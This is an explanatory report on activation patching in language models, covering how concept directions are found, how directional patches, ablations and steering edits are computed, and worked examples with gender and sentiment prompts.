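# Patching concept directions in the residual stream: how single-layer edits are made and when their effects can be predicted

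## What does it mean to patch a concept direction?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next word. Between input and output, the text exists only as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent, and patching a concept direction is one of their experiments. A researcher chooses a direction in the model's internal vectors that seems to track a concept, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, changes the vector along that direction at a single layer while the model runs, and observes the effect on the output. If the output changes as it would if the sentence were about a woman instead of a man, that is some evidence that the model uses the direction for gender.

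Researchers need to edit a model's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) to find out whether the information in them affects the model's output. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can often read gender from them, but this is only evidence that the information is present. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to decoding a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might manage it, but it wouldn't follow that the pond represents the word.

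### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. If each word in "The king from Paris said that" is one token, six vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately.

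Attention layers move information between tokens. The vector at "that" starts out with no information about kings. Unless an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) brings information over from "king", the model has no basis for predicting "he" over "she" as the next word. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "that" can contain information about every word in the sentence, but the vector at "king" never contains anything about Paris.

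Every layer reads from these vectors through a linear projection and adds its result back in. After two blocks, then, the vector at any token is

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where e is the embedding and the a's and m's are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. This running sum is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do remove things, by reading a piece of the stream and writing back its negative. After the last block the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, the logit, for each item in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities.

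Before each layer reads the vector, the model normalises it, or rescales it to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their account because, up to a variable scaling, one can merge it into the neighbouring weights. That scaling matters when editing the stream, because if an edit makes the vector longer, normalisation shrinks everything in it before the next layer reads it, including the parts the researcher meant to leave alone.

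### Activation patching, step by step

Patching a concept direction is a narrower form of activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Here the donor prompt is "The queen from Paris said that" and the receiver prompt is "The king from Paris said that".

1. Run the donor and save its activations.
2. Run the receiver and note the logits of "she" and "he".
3. Run the receiver again, and at one layer and one token overwrite the activation with the one saved from the donor.
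4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual on the altered vector.
5. Compare the logits with those from the unedited run.

The procedure therefore uses two prompts and three forward passes, the same count given in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts. Other authors call the donor the source, and the receiver the destination, target or base.

What a patching experiment can find depends on how the two prompts differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that for the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian translation would locate where the model keeps the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate its handling of the landmark. The king and queen prompts are both in English, both concern someone from Paris, and both lead up to a pronoun, so patching between them can't locate where the model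 handles any of these shared features. If the donor prompt had been "The queen from Rome said that", a patch at "that" would also have brought in whatever the vector held about Rome.

A patch's effect also depends on the layer and token. After the last block, the logits depend only on the vector at "that", so a patch there reproduces the donor's answer by construction and is uninformative. A patch at "king" in a late layer may have no effect, because attention has already copied the gender information to "that". Researchers therefore usually test patches at many layers and tokens.

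Patching experiments on "he" and "she" date from the method's early days. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed the idea from medical statistics, where it can separate a drug's own effect from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for its side effects. In their experiments, a neuron or an attention head played the role of the aspirin. To measure its indirect effect, they kept the input fixed and set the component to the value it would have had under a different input, which is what a patch does. They worked mainly with versions of GPT-2 and compared prompts like "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) reused their set of 5,083 such sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still includes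 pairs of the same form.

### Measuring the effect

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it can be calculated from published figures. Vig and colleagues report that after "The nurse said that" the model gave "she" 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a logit difference of about +1.98. After "The man said that" it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%, a difference of about −2.57. Changing "nurse" to "man" therefore lowered the logit difference by about 4.55.

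*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference over the alternatives, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most. A change that promotes pronouns in general, raising the logits for "she" and "he" equally, leaves the difference unchanged. Layers add their contributions to the stream, and the logit difference is close to linear in the stream, so their effects on it roughly add up. Effects on probabilities don't add up this way, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

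To compare prompts, researchers usually divide by the gap between the two unedited runs:

normalised effect = (patched − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

where each term is a logit difference. Zero means that the patch did nothing and 1 means that it took the receiver all the way to the donor's value. *A Implies B* (2024) uses a calibrated score of this sort. The score can exceed 1 if the edit overshoots, and it can go negative if the edit pushes the wrong way.

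The score can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model tends to flatten its preferences, which looks like progress because the receiver starts out favouring the "wrong" answer. In the example above, with the man as receiver and the nurse as donor, a patch that erased the pronoun preference and left the logit difference at zero would score 0.57 without conveying anything feminine. A middling score is therefore hard to interpret without checking the separate logits of "she" and "he".

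### Why edit one coordinate?

Patching the whole vector transfers much more than a single concept. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The prediction requires that a possessive pronoun is likely to come next, that the previous token was "princess", and that princesses usually go with female pronouns, and the two largest contributions arrive through different pathways. Kings and queens also differ in more than gender (for example, in chess, playing cards and bees). If swapping the whole vector turns "he" into "she", one can conclude little more than that the vector contained the difference between the prompts somewhere.

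The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The classic example comes from word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one formal version, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If that were literally true, the activation at "that" would contain one term for gender and others for Paris, for royalty and for the grammar of reported speech, and a researcher could replace the gender term and leave the others unchanged. To do so, the researcher would change the activation's coordinate, which is its scalar projection onto the gender direction.

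People use "linear" in different senses, though. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three ideas: that pairs like king/queen and man/woman all differ along a shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They then prove that these ideas are connected. If gender has a direction in their sense, adding it to the model's vector for the context makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative probability of "king" and the French "roi". This holds only for concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't change from English to both languages at once.

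The theorem is the best theoretical argument for editing a single coordinate. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that it applies only to the last layer, just before the logits, whereas in experiments edits tend to work best in the middle layers. Projection also depends on which directions count as perpendicular, and training doesn't settle that. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and skew the model's context vectors, compensate in its word vectors, and get exactly the same predictions, even though the angles between directions change. Ordinary Euclidean geometry may therefore be the wrong way to define an edit that leaves everything else alone.

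Not every concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. That seems right, so success with king and queen in one model is weak evidence about other cases.

### Four edits, and what they can show

Four kinds of edit recur in this report. A full patch replaces the receiver's whole activation at one layer and token with the donor's. A directional patch replaces only the coordinate along the concept direction. Directional ablation sets that coordinate to zero or to its average over many inputs. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to the activation, regardless of the coordinate's original value.

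*Beyond Components* (2025) describes an edit close to a directional patch. The edit replaced a model's values along a set of gender-associated directions with the averages for the opposite gender, and the model switched almost entirely from "he" to "she" and vice versa. The edit also amplified those directions, so the flips don't come from the swap alone.

The result of an edit can support a claim that a coordinate is sufficient for an answer, or that it is necessary. If copying the queen's gender coordinate into the king's run produces "she", the coordinate was sufficient, given everything else already in the king's run. It was necessary in the queen's run if ablating it there removes the model's preference for "she".

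Neither claim implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why. Suppose the model stores gender in two places and answers "she" only if both are feminine. Patching the queen's value into just one place in the king's run changes nothing, although both places matter. Patching the king's value into either place in the queen's run is enough to lose "she". Now suppose that one feminine value is enough. Either patch works on the king's run, but replacing one value in the queen's run changes nothing because the other is still feminine. When a patch leaves the output unchanged, the patched activation may therefore still have contained relevant information that needed a partner or had a duplicate. The statement in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere is too strong.

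### What the method takes for granted

To read a directional patch as evidence about how the model handles a concept, one has to accept four assumptions.

1. The direction is the right one. Lee and colleagues note that researchers use the word "gender" both for the step from "king" to "queen" and for the stereotypes that sentences about nurses bring out, and these need not share a direction. A probe can also pick up the company a concept keeps. If the French text in its training data were mostly about men, it could end up partly measuring French.

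2. The rest of the activation can stay fixed. The edited vector is that of a king from Paris in every respect except one coordinate. This makes sense if gender can vary independently of everything else in the vector, and if the chosen coordinate captures gender alone. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes perpendicular concept directions as the ideal setting, in which an edit has no unintended side effects.

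3. The edited state is one the model could be in. A full patch at least inserts a vector that some real prompt produced, even if the neighbouring tokens no longer match it. A directional patch builds a vector that perhaps no prompt would ever produce. Millière and Buckner ask that a change in behaviour should not be explainable as the mere result of pushing the model away from its training data, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score text, carries a similar warning about patching, above all about overwriting activations with zeros.

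4. Later layers treat the edited state as they treat a natural one. They might instead compensate for the change, as when backup attention heads take over from a head that researchers have disabled, or the edit might reach the output through a route that ordinary prompts never use. In that last case "she" would appear just as predicted, and the experiment would still give the wrong account of how the model normally gets there.

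## Where does the direction come from?

Researchers commonly find a concept direction in one of four ways, and the result of a directional patch depends on which one they used. The methods need different data and can give different directions for the same concept in the same model. Below, h is the activation at one layer and one token, and u is a unit vector.

### Four constructions

The simplest is the difference of class means. A researcher collects sentences that express the concept and sentences that don't, records h for each, averages the two groups and subtracts:

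u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. This needs one yes-or-no label per sentence and no training. The labels decide what the direction means, though. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed such directions for 17 concepts from about 250 sentence pairs each. Human raters who checked a sample of the pairs found that for moral valence, the sentences meant to lack the concept were morally bad rather than neutral. The direction therefore runs from bad to good, and not from "no moral content" to "some". High classification accuracy wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because good and bad sentences are easy to tell apart.

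The number of sentences needed also varies by model. Henry estimated each direction twice, on separate halves of the data. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. In Gemma-2-2B it was only 0.76, and Henry estimates that this model needs roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for a stable estimate.

A linear probe uses the same labelled activations but trains a classifier on them. Logistic regression, for example, chooses weights w and an offset b to minimise

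Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the label. The direction is w divided by its length. When there are more dimensions than examples, which is common, many different w's classify the training data perfectly, and the choice among them depends on details of the training.

Neither method uses any information about what the model does with h. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does. It starts from an arbitrary u and makes a directional patch along it:

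h′ = h_receiver + (u·h_donor − u·h_receiver) u

Gradient descent then adjusts u over many pairs to make the donor's answer more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The general version trains a rotation of the whole space, so that a concept can occupy several dimensions. DAS needs pairs of prompts, access to gradients, and the answer the model should give if only this concept changed ("she" for the king and queen prompts). Because DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, it can also find directions that work through a dormant pathway.

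A sparse autoencoder needs no labels to train. It is a small network that reconstructs activations while keeping most of its internal units at zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the unit activations f. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and is a candidate concept direction. Training requires a very large collection of activations, and the researcher still needs examples afterwards to work out which single unit, if any, corresponds to gender. Across Henry's 17 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder direction closest to the difference of means had a cosine of 0.51 to 0.84 with it, or an angle of roughly 33 to 59 degrees. Some of that gap is probably estimation error, because the difference of means is unstable in this model.

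### Reading a concept and writing it

A direction reads a concept well if a researcher can use it to tell from an activation whether the concept is present, and writes it well if editing the activation along it changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept would. A two-dimensional example shows how the best direction for reading can differ from the best direction for writing.

Suppose that going from masculine to feminine text moves the average activation by (1, 0). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8:

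μ₊ − μ₋ = (1, 0), Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the best linear probe is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Here

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

so w points along (1, −0.8). The angle between this and the difference of means is arctan(0.8), or about 39 degrees.

The probe uses a coordinate that has nothing to do with gender because it can remove unrelated variation from one that does. Suppose the second coordinate tracks formality, and formal text also scores higher on the first coordinate. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first then removes the variation due to formality. The class averages stay 1 apart, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. With equally common classes, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

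We can use the probe to patch between a donor and a receiver that sit exactly at their class averages. The probe's unit vector is (0.78, −0.62) and the donor's coordinate along it is 0.78 higher, so the patch adds (0.61, −0.49). On average, a real change to feminine text adds (1, 0), so the patch makes only 61% of the change in the first coordinate and also lowers the second. If later layers use the second coordinate for formality, the output may become less formal as well as more feminine. A patch along the difference of means would have added exactly (1, 0). If only the probe is available, multiplying it by the covariance recovers that direction, since Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0).

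The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of sentences, so if the feminine examples happen to be more formal, the direction will include formality as well as gender.

DAS uses u both to read the donor's coordinate and to write it into the receiver, so the choice of u is a compromise. If the later layers were linear and read the activation along a direction r, the average effect of the patch would be (r·u)(u·(μ₊ − μ₋)), which is largest when u lies halfway between r and the difference of means. If r were the probe direction above, the u found by DAS would be about 19 degrees from each. A sparse autoencoder avoids this compromise by using separate vectors, with encoder rows for reading and decoder columns for writing.

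In real models, probes and differences of means usually detect a concept about equally well. Henry compared them on 102 combinations of model and concept using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Logistic regression probes averaged 0.998 and differences of means averaged 0.965, but the median gap was 0.008. Most of the gap in averages came from a minority of cases, concentrated in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorization.

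That comparison covers only reading. For writing, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difference of class means changed a language model's identification of a picture from "dog" to "cat" in at most one of 24 cases, while directions computed from the model's gradients did so in 22 to 24.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues found two kinds of direction at the model's last layer, one for reading a concept from the context and one for changing it. At that layer the model's score for a word y in context x is λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the context vector and γ(y) is the word's output vector, or unembedding. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") can be used to read gender, because its dot product with λ(x) is exactly the logit difference between the two words. A direction shared by such differences is γ̄. The direction for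 changing gender is λ̄, from their theorem, and adding it to λ(x) favours feminine words. Under the ordinary dot product, γ̄ and λ̄ can point in different directions, and the causal inner product is an attempt to reconcile them.

The causal inner product replaces the ordinary one. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines it through the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary:

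⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Under this product, the directions for concepts that can vary independently should be roughly perpendicular. The product also converts the reading direction γ̄ into the writing direction λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄.

Changing coordinates gives the same result. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shared space formed by multiplying word vectors by an invertible matrix A and context vectors by the inverse of its transpose. This is the compensated stretching described earlier, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. With A = Cov(γ)^(−1/2), γ̄ and λ̄ become the same vector. Similarly, rescaling the activations in the earlier example so that their within-class covariance is the identity removes the 39-degree angle.

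However, the matrix in the example describes the spread of activations over sentences, whereas the one Park and colleagues use describes the spread of output vectors over the vocabulary, and the two need not agree. Their theory also covers only the last layer, so the causal inner product is probably a reasonable guess at best for an edit in the middle of the network.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

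The directions for reading and writing a concept can even have opposite signs. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of individual attention heads before they enter the residual stream. They used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, with five concepts including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. For each head, they computed a difference of class means and kept the head if this vector separated the classes well. They then steered each of these heads with multiples of its vector and scored the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

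One Qwen vector detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the answers steadily less wealth-seeking. Torop and colleagues report 45 such inverted vectors, three for each combination of model and concept. They chose only the strongest, so their results show that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

Torop and colleagues' last experiment gives a better idea of whether the problem matters in practice. It modified inference-time intervention, an established method that steers many heads at once. The method chooses the heads whose vectors detect the concept best and steers them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues checked how steering each head affected the concept's coordinate in later heads, and flipped the sign for heads that lowered it. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

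It is less clear how far this applies to the residual stream. When a concept is present, many heads change their outputs together, and the model's behaviour reflects the total. One head can push against the concept while the others outweigh it. A difference of means in the residual stream combines the contributions of all earlier heads at that token, so inversion is less likely there, though still possible because other tokens carry information too.

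### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose that a steering vector v has the right sign and changes the output as intended. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this still doesn't make v the model's own direction for the concept, because other vectors would have done the same. For a small edit of strength α, the logits change by about αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

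J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does, to first order. So does v plus any multiple of v₀.

The algebra is right, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be inert on all of them. The evidence that many such vectors exist is weaker than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. They estimate the number from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find only 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, regardless of how many dimensions affect the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the inactive dimensions have no effect on the logits.

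They also tested the claim on generated text by steering Llama and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to v. Classifiers found little difference in the text, with average effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. In another test, vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, even though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. This second comparison is hard to interpret because the effect sizes compare two steered outputs and would also be small if neither vector had much effect.

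The logits give less support. When the perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it moved Qwen's logits about as far as the original steering had: 40.9 against 43.7 for formality, and 118.2 against 113.1 for truthfulness. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts are smaller than the distance between the logits produced by steering with v and those produced by steering with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio is 0.67 to 0.73. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so a ratio near 0.71 would be unsurprising even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are lower and harder to explain this way.

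I think a narrower version of their conclusion holds: many vectors can produce the same score on a coarse measure such as formality, so a good score doesn't identify the model's own direction. This problem affects directional patching a little less than steering. In the two-dimensional example, if later layers ignored the second coordinate, steering with (1, 0) or (1, 1) would have the same effect, but patching along (1, 1) would have half the effect of patching along (1, 0). This is because projecting onto the unit vector along (1, 1) captures only 0.71 of the gap between the class averages, and adding that amount along the vector changes the first coordinate by only 0.71 of it.

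### One layer, one token

A direction is also specific to the layer where the researcher found it. Every block adds to the residual stream, so a vector that separates masculine from feminine text at layer 10 may not do so at layer 20.

Henry measured this in 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At each layer, Henry computed the difference of means at the final token and a separation score, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The score rises and falls with depth, and Henry cut the network into segments at the low points between peaks. The directions at the first and last layers of a segment had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a change that large, given the 0.97 agreement between separate halves of the data. However, Henry measured that agreement at the peak layer, where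 the estimates are cleanest. The average cosine also depends on where the cuts fall, because the direction can rotate more over a longer segment.

Henry's method takes the direction from the last layer of a segment and applies it at the next layer, which Henry calls the handoff layer. If the segment runs to the end of the network, its last layer is also the handoff layer. To test the direction, Henry removed it from the activations at the handoff layer and measured how much class separation was left at the model's final layer. Over 472 concept–model pairs, this reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a single random direction reduced it by an average of 0.07%. Henry tried ten random directions for each pair, and in every pair removing the concept direction reduced the separation more than removing any of the ten.

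Random directions are a weak control because, in a space with d dimensions, a random unit vector has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any given direction. Henry notes that 0.07% is about what this predicts. The 472 pairs also exclude 21, mostly from GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation. Henry measured separation between activations, not the text the models produced, so the result shows that the direction affects later activations but not whether it affects the answers.

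The evidence for the choice of layer was weaker. Ablating at the handoff layers removed more separation than ablating at the peaks in 341 of 493 pairs (69%). But compared with ablating the same number of other layers at a similar depth, it removed more in only 263 pairs (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The first version of the paper, in May 2026, claimed a 32.5-point advantage over depth-matched layers, but the August revision withdraws that claim. Edits at later layers may look stronger only because fewer layers remain to rebuild what the edit removed. The safest course is to re-estimate the direction at the layer one plans to edit.

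The same advice applies to tokens. The difference of means at "king" or "queen" contains everything that separates the two words at that layer, not just gender. The difference at "that" contains only what attention has copied there, which is probably closer to what the model uses to choose a pronoun. In the dog and cat experiment, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues found that the gradient-based direction that worked at the image tokens changed no answers when they added it at the text tokens of the question.

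## What is computed when a direction is patched?

Let h be the receiver's activation at one layer and token, g the donor's activation at the same place, and d a unit vector for the concept (the u of the previous section). The coordinate of h is the dot product d·h. Each of these edits adds a multiple of d to h:

directional patch: h + (d·g − d·h) d

zero ablation: h − (d·h) d

mean ablation: h + (m − d·h) d

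steering: h + αd

Here m is the average coordinate over some set of inputs, and α is a number the researcher picks. The first three edits all set the coordinate to a target t by adding (t − d·h)d, where t is the donor's coordinate, zero or m. Steering has no target and adds αd whatever the current coordinate is.

The term "directional activation patching" comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which used it for a method that Geiger and colleagues had introduced as "distributed interchange intervention". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) made directional ablation widely known.

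The formulas are correct only if d has length 1. If a researcher uses a raw difference of class means of length 2, zero ablation subtracts four times the component it should, and the coordinate becomes −3 times its original value.

### One example through every edit

With direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), receiver h = (2, 1, 2) and donor g = (0.5, 2.75, 1), the receiver's coordinate along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the donor's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.75 = 2.5. The directional patch therefore adds (2.5 − 2.0)d = 0.5d = (0.3, 0.4, 0) to h.

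| Edit | Result | New coordinate | After the same edit again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full patch | (0.5, 2.75, 1) | 2.5 | no change |
| Directional patch | (2.3, 1.4, 2) | 2.5 | no change |
| Zero ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | no change |
| Mean ablation, m = 2.25 | (2.15, 1.2, 2) | 2.25 | no change |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | (2.3, 1.4, 2) | 2.5 | (2.6, 1.8, 2), coordinate 3.0 |

The directional patch moves the activation by 0.5, while the full patch moves it by about 2.5. The directional patch can also move individual entries away from the donor's values, because it copies a weighted sum of the entries rather than each entry. Here the donor's first entry is 0.5 and the receiver's is 2, yet the patch raises the receiver's to 2.3. The patch also changes the vector's length from 3 to 3.35, while zero ablation reduces it to 2.24. Some researchers rescale the result to restore the original length.

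Repeating the patch changes nothing, because the coordinate already equals the donor's, which makes the difference in the formula zero. Repeating the steering edit adds another 0.5d, for a total of (0.6, 0.8, 0).

On this receiver, steering with α = 0.5 happens to give the same vector as the patch. On a receiver whose coordinate started at 3.0, the patch would lower it to 2.5 and steering would raise it to 3.5. Steering moves every input by the same amount, so two inputs that differed by 1 along d still differ by 1, and a probe at that layer could tell them apart as well as before. Ablation leaves all inputs with the same coordinate, so it moves each one by a different amount.

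*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) makes the same distinction between a fixed edit and one that depends on the prompt. The distinction affects how to interpret an average effect. An ablation may have little effect on average because most prompts' coordinates were already near the target, so the edits to them were tiny. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so a weak average effect can't be explained this way.

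### Patching several directions at once

Some concepts need more than one direction. To patch a subspace, a researcher puts orthonormal vectors (each of length 1, all perpendicular to one another) into the columns of a matrix V. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula:

h + VVᵀ(g − h)

The matrix VVᵀ is an orthogonal projector, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. If V has one column, the formula is the directional patch. If V has as many columns as the activation has dimensions, VVᵀ is the identity matrix and the result is g, a full patch.

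Concept directions are rarely perpendicular, and putting them straight into V gives the wrong answer. Add a second direction to the example, e = (1, 0, 0), whose cosine with d is 0.6. Along e the receiver's coordinate is 2 and the donor's is 0.5. Summing the two single patches gives

h + 0.5d − 1.5e = (0.8, 1.4, 2)

which has coordinates 1.6 and 0.8 where the donor has 2.5 and 0.5. Patching one direction after the other doesn't help. If d goes first, the result is (0.5, 1.4, 2), which matches the donor along e but has a coordinate of only 1.42 along d. If e goes first, the result is (1.34, 2.12, 2), which matches along d and misses along e.

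One remedy is to orthonormalise the directions first. Subtracting from e its component along d and rescaling what is left gives (0.8, −0.6, 0). Patching along d and this new vector produces (0.5, 2.75, 2), which matches the donor in both coordinates. The other remedy is to keep d and e and solve for both multiples together. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix D, the multiples are

c = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ(g − h)

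which gives 2.19 for d and −2.81 for e, and the same final activation.

Solving jointly can also change one concept while holding another fixed. The single patch along d raised the coordinate along e from 2 to 2.3 because a directional patch leaves only components perpendicular to d unchanged. Adding (0, 0.625, 0) instead raises the coordinate along d by 0.5 and leaves the coordinate along e at 2. This edit is longer than the original 0.5, and its length would grow without limit as the two directions approached each other.

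Patching a subspace with more dimensions doesn't always work better. Tigges and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train subspaces of one, two and three dimensions on templated film reviews, and tested them in Pythia-1.4b. All three worked about equally well on the templates. On real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the one-dimensional subspace flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, the two-dimensional in 49.0% and the three-dimensional in 39.4%. The extra dimensions probably fitted peculiarities of the templates.

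### Why zero is an arbitrary origin

A coordinate of zero does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Suppose we added the same constant vector c to every activation at some layer and subtracted it wherever a later layer reads the stream. The model's outputs would stay exactly the same, but every coordinate would shift by d·c. The directional patch would still give the same output, because c cancels in d·g − d·h, and so would mean ablation, because m shifts along with the coordinates. Zero ablation would give a different output, so its result depends on a choice of origin that has no effect on the unedited model.

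The choice matters most when activations share a large mean. Suppose that masculine sentences have an average coordinate of 2.0 and feminine ones 2.5, and that h and g are typical of their classes. Zero ablation then moves h by 2.0, four times the gap between the two averages, and away from the feminine one. If later layers responded in proportion to the coordinate, an edit meant to remove gender would make the output strongly masculine. Mean ablation would set the coordinate to m = 2.25, halfway between the classes, if the data contained equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences. If nine sentences in ten were masculine, m would be 2.05.

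*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises ablation to zero for setting a behaviour to an unpredictable level near the origin. It proposes measuring the coordinate from the average of examples that lack the behaviour, so that the target has a known meaning.

Swapping a concept for its opposite raises the same problem. One common formula, h − 2(d·h)d, reverses the sign of the coordinate. In the example, this changes the coordinate from 2.0 to −2.0, which is far from the feminine average. Reflecting about the mean, with h + 2(m − d·h)d, changes it from 2.0 to 2.5.

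Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, work out when zero ablation is the best available edit. They compare it with the edit in *LEACE* (2023), which removes all covariance between the activation and the concept label while moving activations as little as possible on average. They prove that zero ablation along the difference of class means does this when the activations have zero mean and their covariance is the identity matrix, two conditions that real activations generally don't meet. For one yes-or-no concept, the general solution is

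h′ = h − [r·(h − μ) / (r·δ)] δ, with r = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference of class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance of the activations. The edit measures the concept along r, which is the direction of the best linear probe, and then writes along δ.

In the gender and formality example from the previous section, δ = (1, 0) and r points along (1, −0.8). Mean ablation along δ sets the first coordinate to a constant, which destroys all the information it contained, including information about formality. The LEACE edit subtracts only the part of the first coordinate that formality can't account for. Both edits make the class averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations less. With equally common classes, the average squared change is 1.25 for mean ablation and 0.61 for LEACE.

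*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean in convolutional image networks. This may be because the units in those networks were usually inactive, so later layers mostly received zeros from them during training. A coordinate in the residual stream has no such default value.

The units of a sparse autoencoder do have a natural off value, since each is at zero on most inputs. Ablating a unit differs from zeroing a coordinate because it subtracts only the unit's own contribution, which is its activation times its decoder direction. Guo and colleagues leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place when they ablate units. If a unit contributed 0.7 of the receiver's coordinate of 2.0, ablating it would lower the coordinate to 1.3. The remaining 1.3 comes from other units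 and the error, which also have components along d.

### Which layer, which tokens and how often

The formulas don't specify where in the network to apply them. An edit "at layer 10" could be made before or after block 10, and only an edit made before it changes the input to that block's attention and MLP layers. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) replaces the residual stream before each block, one layer at a time, to find where a model processes positive and negative sentiment. The stream after block 10 is the same vector as the stream before block 11, so a study that patched after each block would report every location one layer earlier. The direction and the donor's coordinate should come from the same point in the network where the edit is made.

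One can also edit a single component's output before it is added to the stream. This changes only that component's contribution and leaves in place whatever earlier layers wrote along d.

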